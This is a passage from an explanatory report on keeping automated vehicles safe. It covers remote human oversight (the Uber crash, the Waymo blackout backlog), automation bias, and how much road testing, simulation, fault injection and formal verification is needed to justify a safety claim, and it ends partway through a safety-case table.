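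The same operator may be a good safeguard against slower dangers. If the shuttle has stopped on a railway crossing, a train is due in 40 s, and the shuttle needs 11 s after a command to clear the rails, the operator has to decide within 29 s. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues call this limit the Last Time To Decide in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*. They define it as the deadline minus the time the action takes, and apply it to jobs such as relieving an overloaded power line. An operator who needs 5 s to assess the scene has to open the shuttle's request within 24 s, so whether the shuttle clears the rails in time depends mostly on how busy the control room is.

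### The operator in the Uber car

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a person in the driver's seat whose job was to take over. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. This operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 s before the impact, looked up about 1 s before it, and began to steer 0.02 s before it.

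Other safeguards could have helped, but Uber had removed or weakened them:

- The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off during tests to avoid possible radar interference.
- Uber's software suppressed hard braking for 1 s after detecting an emergency, so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software didn't use it to soften one.
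- Uber had stopped using a second operator about five months earlier, after a new tablet made it easier to record events. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.
- A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

Each of the first three decisions made the operator more important, and without the video reviews Uber had little idea whether she was watching the road. The software did not calculate that a collision was imminent until 1.2 s before impact, which is less time than the hypothetical lorry driver needs just to react.

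The car and its operator are not independent channels. Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when those failures are rare. The software's good record therefore makes the person a weaker backup. A company is also most likely to cut supervision once the software starts to perform well.

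Uber later brought back the second operator and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It installed a camera system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also stopped suppressing emergency braking and kept the Volvo's own safety system on. Uber changed the frequency of its radar to prevent the interference that had led it to turn that system off.

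### Why capable people miss things

The Uber operator was an extreme case because she chose to watch a show, but attention also fades in people who are trying to do the job. In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the gauges. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. Participants monitored the gauges well when that was their only task. This is a reason to be wary of giving a safety operator a second job, even a small one like using Uber's tablet.

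Automation bias affects even people who are paying attention. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as favouring an automated system's recommendations and ignoring those from other sources. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating in 82% and 46% of cases, respectively. A wrong rating isn't always a missed cancer, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than they should be in a working clinic. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a specialist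 will catch most of an AI's mistakes.

Few studies have examined the people who do these jobs. Bach and colleagues searched for empirical studies, published from 2011 to April 2023, in which the intended users worked with an AI system in a safety-critical industry. Of 481 search results, 13 qualified.

Mode confusion occurs when a person gives a command that would make sense in a different mode from the one the machine is in. In 1992 an Air Inter airliner flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which the same setting meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, several times as steep. A shuttle operator could make a similar mistake if "hold" kept a shuttle stationary until further notice in one mode but for only 30 s in another.

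People can also learn to ignore alarms when there are too many. Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 patients over 31 days in a hospital's intensive care units, and reported in 2014 that 88.8% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false, so a nurse who assumes such an alarm is false will usually be right. Suppose five operators share the alarms from 100 shuttles, each shuttle raises one alarm an hour, and one alarm in 500 is real. Each operator handles 20 alarms an hour and gets a real one about every 25 hours, or once in three shifts.

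### Do people lose the skill?

A person who takes over from a failed AI has to do the task without it. The best recent evidence on whether that ability fades comes from doctors who use AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss. The review reports that Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the kind of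 patients or another trend over those months could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

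| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' figure seems to have been higher after AI mostly because the mix of doctors doing the procedures changed. The three who had found polyps least often before AI each did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the increase nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. The experienced group's result is statistically compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the Polish result, although it followed each doctor for longer and was planned in advance.

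Training with AI may even improve skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. Skill loss seems plausible but unproven, and employers can measure it by having staff occasionally work without the AI.

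### One control room, a hundred shuttles

A remote operator usually looks after many vehicles. Suppose five operators serve 100 shuttles, each shuttle needs help once an hour, and each request takes 2 minutes. The requests then take up 200 of the operators' 300 combined minutes each hour, or 67% of their time.

Some requests will still have to wait, because they don't arrive at even intervals. The standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying request lengths, predicts that all five operators will be busy when a third of requests arrive, and that nearly one in four requests will wait longer than the 24 s available to the shuttle on the railway crossing. The control room therefore needs a way to put urgent requests first, even on a normal day. At 1.5 requests per shuttle per hour the operators have no spare time, and above that rate the queue keeps growing.

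If all 100 shuttles request help at once, each operator has 20 requests to handle, and the last shuttle waits 40 minutes for an answer. This is a common-cause failure, like fog that blinds two sensors, because one event triggers all the requests that the staffing plan treats as independent.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The robotaxi company Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation first. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager testified that there were few problems at first, then a growing overload as the blackout continued into the evening.

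KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stood still for two minutes or longer. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, gives nearly 1,600 stoppages, a count that could include the same car twice. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), says stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

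Stopping to request human input was a cautious choice for each car, but together the stopped cars became a hazard for other people. Some robotaxis also blocked others. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, such a jam may be hard to clear if the company handles each car separately, because some have to move before others can.

Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (February 2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, compared with 20 for the invented shuttles. If 1,500 cars had asked 70 agents for help at the same moment, and each request had taken 2 minutes, the last answer would have come after about 43 minutes. The comparison is rough because the real requests came in over several hours and the agents also served other cities.

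Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the backlog, but the rule for when a car asks for help is part of the software's design, and that rule determines how many people the company needs.

Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This reduces the load on staff during a power cut, but it also removes a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, so the company needs evidence that the cars cross safely without it. The other remedy is more staff. Waymo told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but, KQED reports, gave no numbers.

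### Designing the operator's job

The operator's screen should show what the operator needs for the next decision, starting with how much time is left to make it. For the shuttle on the crossing, it should show a countdown, the live video, and the AI's best guess with how uncertain it is. It should also state plainly who is in control and what will happen if nobody answers. Because remote video arrives late, the screen should show how old the picture is. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven American companies about remote assistance and found that each sets its own limit for this delay.

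An alert should tell the operator what to do and by when. Events that need no action belong in a log. If a power cut causes 60 shuttles to request help, the software can group the requests so that an operator answers only once, though a wrong answer would then affect all 60 shuttles. Fire crews and dispatchers need a separate line with its own staff. A 2024 California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

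Designers also have to decide what the person may override. Waymo's remote agents advise the cars but don't drive them, and The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special response team can move a stopped car. But advice can still be dangerous. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", according to preliminary NTSB findings, and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

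The car had taken the right precaution, but a person's wrong answer cancelled it. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that this incident casts doubt on that claim. A safer rule for the invented shuttle would let any operator make it more cautious at once, but still require the guard to approve any command that makes it less cautious. Where the guard can't check an operator's answer, as with a school bus, a second person could confirm it. That takes longer, but the shuttle is stationary and can usually wait.

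An AI can also check a person's decisions. Mussi and colleagues describe railway control rooms in which an AI might reschedule trains by itself, suggest changes for a dispatcher to approve, or check the dispatcher's own plan. The last arrangement may reduce automation bias, because the dispatcher has to think before seeing the AI's answer. It is slower, so it is better suited to handling a delayed train than an emergency.

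Staffing should be based on the worst plausible surge in requests. A company can keep trained people on call, limit how many vehicles it runs per operator, or withdraw vehicles early when requests start to climb. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Cummings also wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Whatever the staffing, the shuttle's automatic fallback has to keep it safe when nobody answers.

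### Testing whether oversight works

A rule that operators must stay alert is not evidence that they do. These tests produce some.

| Question | Test | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can operators act in time? | Mix simulated emergencies into ordinary shifts without warning | The slowest responses come after the last time to decide |
| Do they catch bad advice? | Put wrong AI suggestions among right ones in a simulator | They accept most of the wrong ones |
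| Do they know the mode? | Freeze the screen and ask who controls each shuttle and what it will do next | Their answers don't match the log |
| Can they work without the AI? | Schedule regular sessions with it switched off | Results fall below the level from before the AI arrived |
| Can the team handle a surge? | Make every simulated shuttle ask for help at once, with two operators absent | Urgent requests wait too long |

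An assessor should ask for the whole spread of response times. An average of 5 s could mean that 95 responses in 100 take 4 s and the other five take 24 s. The tests should also use ordinary staff at the end of a night shift, not the team that designed the display.

Records from normal operation matter as well. Uber had videos that would have shown operators using their phones. For robotaxis, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders can't yet work out how close a control room is to overload.

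### Safeguard or scapegoat

Keeping people involved helps because they can recognise situations that no designer listed, and they may know things the software doesn't, such as why the police have closed a street. Cummings says the whole point of remote operations is to have humans there when the system doesn't respond as it should. In Norway, inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI than without it, so a person and an AI together can do better than the person alone. In NTSB's reconstruction of the Uber crash, an attentive operator would probably have saved the pedestrian.

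But naming a person as the safeguard can shift blame without reducing risk. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed the company's poor risk assessment, oversight and handling of complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

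She neglected her job and shares the blame, but Uber chose to depend on one person's constant attention and had the means to check it. The remote operator of the hypothetical shuttle has a better excuse. If the shuttle hits someone who stepped out 20 m ahead, even perfect attention would not have helped, and a company that had listed the operator as the safeguard would have known this from its own timing figures.

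## How much testing and proof is enough

A stopwatch was enough to show that a remote operator couldn't protect pedestrians from the hypothetical shuttle, but showing that a safeguard works takes far more evidence. Severe failures must be very rare for a system to be safe enough to use, so a team can drive for a long time without one even if the system is too dangerous.

### The zero-failure rule

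Let p be the chance of a severe collision on each kilometre, and assume that the kilometres are independent of one another. The chance of driving n kilometres without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or worse, a team drives without a collision until that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p.

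The shuttle's operator tolerates one severe collision per 10 million km, so the team needs 30 million km without one. A fleet that drives 20,000 km a day would take 1,500 days, or just over four years. If one collision occurs, the required distance rises to about 47 million km, where a shuttle exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of no more than one collision. The team has to choose its rule before testing starts. If it stops at 30 million km when there have been no collisions but otherwise continues to 47 million km, a shuttle at the limit has two opportunities to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

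Engineers call this "95% confidence". It means that a shuttle at or beyond the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that the shuttle is safe with 95% probability. Even a shuttle twice as good as required, with a true rate of one collision per 20 million km, has only a 22% chance of covering 30 million km without a collision. To pass nine times out of ten, a shuttle has to be about 28 times better than the limit.

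### Testing the guard separately

The guard may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, so by the same rule it must handle 30,000 demands in a row without failing. Testing the guard in ordinary driving saves no time, because the AI gives one dangerous command per 1,000 km, and 30,000 demands would take 30 million km. The team saves time only if it can stage the demands. On a closed track, at one demand every two minutes, 30,000 demands take 1,000 hours.

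The staged demands have to resemble the real ones and occur in the same proportions. If the team cleans the cameras each morning and never tests with a dirty one, the guard can pass all 30,000 tests and still miss every dangerous command caused by dirt on a shared camera.

The risk budget also depends on how often the AI gives dangerous commands, which happens often enough to measure directly. If the team counts no more than 20 in 30,000 km, it can rule out a rate above one per 1,000 km with 95% confidence. But when two claims each have a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong can exceed 5%. Gottschalk and colleagues handle this problem in redundant networks by dividing the allowed error among the claims. If each claim is allowed 2.5%, the shuttle's guard must be tested on about 37,000 demands instead of 30,000, which is still far quicker than four years of driving.

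### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation requires much lower failure rates than the shuttle does. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail on one 10-hour flight in a billion. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure, which is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000. If the baseline of one error in a billion means one failure in a billion hours, the zero-failure rule requires 3 billion hours of testing, or 34 years with 10,000 copies.

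Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve this. Butler and Finelli took the failure rates of a real program after each of its first six fixes and extended the trend. They estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

They allow one exception, for systems that seldom receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. The shuttle's guard partly fits, because it has to prevent harm only about once in 28 hours of driving. The team can skip the uneventful hours, but each test still has to include the seconds of sensor data that lead up to the danger.

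In *Driving to Safety*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety before release by test driving alone.

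Testing only the perception software doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to label the test images. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that a direct comparison with German road deaths would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Several of their inputs are guesses, including a requirement that the machine be at least ten times safer than people. Without that requirement, the cost would still exceed €100 billion.

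### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The zero-failure rule treats the shuttle as a black box, so a team that has proved its guard's code correct and tested its brakes for years has to drive just as far as a team that has done neither. Conservative Bayesian inference takes earlier evidence into account but is designed to avoid giving it too much weight.

In the version that Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed for cars, engineers set a goal ε that is well below the tolerable rate p. They also state θ, their confidence before road testing that the system meets the goal. The method then assumes the worst case that fits those statements. If the test produces no failures, the worst case is a system that fails at exactly the rate ε with probability θ, and otherwise sits just above the limit, where testing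 is least likely to expose it. Every kilometre without a failure shifts the odds towards the good system. To reach odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, the team needs

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The table applies this to the shuttle, with a goal 100 times better than the limit.

| Confidence before driving that the shuttle meets the goal | Distance needed without a severe collision | Time for the fleet |
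|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million km | 2,600 days |
| 50% | 30 million km | 1,490 days |
| 90% | 7.5 million km | 380 days |
| 95% | None | None |

For deaths on American roads, Zhao and colleagues calculate that testing must cover 69 million miles if prior confidence is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. RAND's figure is 275 million.

The danger of the method is that a team that starts with 95% confidence doesn't have to drive at all, as the last row of the table shows. The argument therefore depends on where the starting figure comes from. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest looking at similar systems that engineers verified in a similar way, and using the fraction that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long service. Engineers might be able to estimate this fraction for a simple shutdown device, but it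 is hard to see how they could do so yet for a learned driving system. An assessor should treat "90%" without such a record as an opinion.

The method also never supports a claim that the shuttle is safer than the goal, however far it drives. The basic form of the method assumes that the software and the roads stay the same throughout the test.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost as many as RAND's figure. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but even after a generous allowance for luck, the reduction would be about 85%.

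This doesn't meet RAND's test, which counts only deaths and requires zero. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figure but doesn't report them separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the death rate RAND uses, human drivers would have about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. A single death would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles.

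The evidence also could not have justified the original release, because Waymo collected it while the cars were already carrying passengers without a driver. Waymo presents the figures as a check on its method for deciding when software is ready, not as a replacement for it.

Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has too few miles. None of the areas where it operates gets much snow, and Waymo can't adjust for the time of day with the data on human mileage.

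The average driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. But if such drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average, they would still have 29, compared with Waymo's 3.

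Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, so that comparison probably favours the human drivers.

Figures for individual cities need more caution. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so they would have a 15% chance of having none.

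The crash counts come from reports that Waymo itself files under a federal order. The order requires a report for every crash with an airbag deployment or an alleged injury, and the regulator can investigate gaps. But the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied reports from all American operators and found 26 crashes in which the contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. A language model recognised only 7 of them from the operators' descriptions. Slanted wording should have less effect on Waymo's main figures, which rely mostly on the fixed fields of the reports and, for serious injuries, on police records. When Waymo can't get a police record in time, it marks the severity as unknown, and an assessor should ask how many crashes are in that group.

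An empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle, and that in the more severe crashes, the lack of occupants explained about 42% of the difference in injury rates between automated and human-driven vehicles. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

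**Software changes.** Waymo pools results from every software version since it began driving without human drivers, so years of good results could hide a dangerous new version. According to Waymo (2026), the fleet now covers more than 4 million miles a week. If every car ran a new version, about three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash would show with 95% confidence that the version is no worse than human drivers on that measure. Showing the same for deaths would take well over a year. The question of how much evidence from an old version still counts after an update belongs in the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

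**Independent checks.** Jang reports that Teoh and colleagues at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for driverless Waymo cars than for human drivers. That reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reports for serious injuries, but it also covers milder crashes. Insurance claims offer another check because they don't depend on Waymo's crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re led that study with Waymo, so it is only partly independent.

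Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on city streets where Waymo operates. The evidence doesn't apply to another company's cars or to the invented shuttle.

### What a good average can hide

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes combines very different results.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
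|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. The automated vehicle is usually the one in front. Across all operators, Jang found that automated vehicles rear-ended another vehicle in about 12 severe crashes for every 100 in which they were rear-ended. Abrupt braking could be one reason. Jang found no sign of it in how often the automated vehicles were stationary at impact, but an assessor would still want to see how hard they had braked beforehand.

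Rare conditions are harder to check. If 0.1% of the shuttle's 30 million test kilometres are in fog, the team has 30,000 km of fog data. Driving that distance without a collision rules out only rates above one per 10,000 km, so the shuttle's collision rate in fog could still be a thousand times the overall limit.

Crash statistics leave out some harm, such as the ambulance delay during the San Francisco power cut. Waymo has also recalled its software over specific faults even though its overall record was good. The evidence therefore has to cover each listed hazard separately, as well as the overall safety record.

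### Staging the dangerous situations

Scenario tests let testers create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur on public roads. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving program, on 14 skills in a simulated copy of a University of Michigan test track. To build the test for cars that cut in, they took 11,701 real examples and graded possible situations by how hard the automated car would have to brake. They picked 36 cases, with more from the harder grades, and ran each three times. The program failed the skill if there was a collision in any run.

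Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It had no collisions in the 50 cases where someone crossed at a crosswalk, but it had a collision in 79% of the 33 cases where someone crossed elsewhere. A road test in a town where most people use crosswalks might have missed this weakness for a long time.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. By the zero-failure rule, 36 collision-free cases rule out only failure rates above about 8%, and only for the mix of cases in the test. Repeating each case three times adds less evidence than it seems to, because the runs are nearly identical.

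Liu and colleagues estimated Autoware's crash rate by placing it in simulated traffic where other drivers made dangerous manoeuvres much more often than real drivers do. They corrected for this by giving each crash less weight. For example, if a simulator produces a certain kind of cut-in 1,000 times too often, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Autoware had about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also showed that it stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

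### When to believe a simulator

A simulator can cover 30 million km quickly, but the result is only as reliable as its model of the world. Liu and colleagues tested theirs with simulated human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The types of crash also resembled those in Ann Arbor. This is good evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic, but separate checks are needed to show that the simulator reproduces what a camera sees at dusk or how a particular car brakes.

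For the shuttle, the team could stage the same 50 situations in the simulator and on a closed track. If the simulated shuttle stops in 15 m and the real one takes 17 m, the team has to correct the brake model before it uses any simulated crash rate. It should also compare the distance at which the network first detects a person in each setting, because simulated people are often easier to see than real ones. The team should choose some of the 50 situations only after it finishes adjusting the simulator. Otherwise the comparison may show only that the simulator was adjusted to fit those situations.

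Even a simulator that passes validation can't test a system in conditions its designers left out. If it doesn't model wet leaves, 30 million simulated kilometres provide no evidence of how the system performs on them.

### Injecting faults

In fault injection, testers break something on purpose and watch how the rest of the system responds. They can freeze the shuttle's camera, delay its messages, disconnect the lidar or delete a pedestrian from the list of objects. Each test needs a predicted result. With a person 20 m ahead, the shuttle has 5 m more than it needs to stop, and it covers that distance in 0.5 s. If the testers delete the person from the planner's data for 0.3 s, the shuttle should stop 2 m short of the person. If they do so for 1 s, the planner brakes too late and the guard has to stop the shuttle.

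Such tests are especially good at exposing shared dependencies. If testers blind one camera and both the AI and the guard stop detecting the person, both depend on that camera, which is the flaw that invalidated the original risk budget. One test is enough to reveal this, whereas road testing might take years.

Fault injection shows what happens after a fault but doesn't measure how often the fault occurs, so the team has to get that figure from maintenance records or trial operation. Fault injection also tests only the faults that someone thought to inject, so the scenarios from the hazard analysis are a sensible place to start.

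### Running the AI without letting it drive

Before the AI controls anything, the team can install it in shuttles that people drive. It receives the live sensor data and issues commands, but the commands go only to a log. The team then looks for moments when the AI would have done something dangerous. At 20,000 km a day, driving the 30,000 km needed to measure the rate of dangerous commands would take a day and a half, but covering all seasons would take much longer. The team can run the guard in the same way to see how often it would have stopped the shuttle for no reason.

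The weakness of this method is that the AI's commands are not carried out. A human driver who notices children near the kerb slows down early, so the AI never faces the emergency that its own faster driving would have created. After the first serious disagreement between the AI and the driver, the recording no longer shows what would have happened if the AI had been driving. The team can continue from that moment in a simulator, or let the AI drive on a closed track.

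The next stage is usually to let the AI drive with a person ready to take over. Companies have often counted the miles their cars cover between takeovers, a tempting measure because takeovers are far more common than crashes. Zhao and colleagues say that treating this number as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. A company looks better when it has fewer takeovers, even if the missing ones were necessary. And because people watch a reliable machine less closely, takeovers can become rarer partly because the person is missing dangers.

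### What a proof about a network covers

Testing checks a finite number of cases, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case in a given range. For example, a toy network with a single unit might set the shuttle's braking, in m/s², to 0.5v − 0.1d, or to zero if that is negative, where v is the speed in m/s and d is the distance to an obstacle in metres. For any speed from 9 to 10 m/s and any distance up to 15 m, the lowest possible value is 0.5 × 9 − 0.1 × 15 = 3. The network therefore sets braking to at least 3 m/s² for all of the infinitely many combinations of speed and distance in that range.

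Real networks are harder to verify because they contain many such units, each of which can be on (passing its value along) or off (giving zero). For any one on-off pattern, the network reduces to simple sums like the one above. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification tools avoid checking most of them individually by calculating bounds that settle many patterns at once.

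The classic case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks of 300 units each to replace its table of advice, which took up about 2 gigabytes. Each network takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented a verification tool called Reluplex and used it to check ten requirements on these networks. They proved, for example, that within certain ranges of distance and speed, the networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input that made a network violate another requirement, an error that ordinary testing could easily have missed.

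These proofs cover what the networks advise for given inputs. They don't show that two aircraft will avoid each other. The sensors might report the wrong distance, the aircraft might turn too slowly, or the other pilot might turn the same way. The proofs also treat the arithmetic as exact, but the onboard computer rounds its results.

Newer tools can handle much larger networks, including image classifiers with millions of adjustable numbers, but they usually prove much narrower claims. A typical proof shows that a network's label for one particular picture, such as a photo of a pedestrian, stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. The proof doesn't cover a photo of the same pedestrian in a different coat, or of a different pedestrian. ACAS Xu's five inputs have clear meanings, so engineers can write down "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of numbers, but nobody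 can write down which combinations of a million pixels show a person. Zheng and colleagues say that formal verification of the largest models faces severe problems both with scale and with stating what to prove.

They also point out that a verified property is useful only if it is connected to what the whole system needs. For example, the proof that the toy network always brakes at 3 m/s² or more is correct, but a shuttle travelling at 10 m/s with a person 15 m ahead needs the full 5 m/s². The network commands only 3.5 m/s², so the shuttle would hit the person even though the proved property holds.

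Zheng and colleagues recommend concentrating proofs on parts and interfaces whose correct behaviour engineers can specify. In the shuttle, the obvious choice is the guard, which takes a few numbers as input and must brake whenever anything is closer than 16 m. Proving that it does so could justify some of the prior confidence in the Bayesian calculation and so reduce the distance the fleet has to drive. But the proof assumes the measured distance is correct. The team still has to show, by testing the sensors on real streets, that the guard doesn't receive "20 m" when a person is 12 m away.

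## Writing the safety case and keeping it valid after release

The safety case has to explain why a proof about the guard's code, a set of brake tests and a count of dangerous commands are together enough to justify carrying passengers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case in terms of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

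### A short case for the shuttle

The top claim for the hypothetical shuttle is that it causes at most one severe collision per 10 million km. The claim needs a context, which here is a fixed route in dry or wet weather but not snow, a top speed of 10 m/s, one named software version, and a fleet of 100 shuttles with five remote operators. The safety case should also name whoever accepted this collision rate, because an acceptable rate can't be determined by calculation.

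| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gives at most one dangerous command per 1,000 km | No more than 20 in 30,000 km while people drove and the AI's commands went to a log | The AI never faced the emergencies that its own driving would create |
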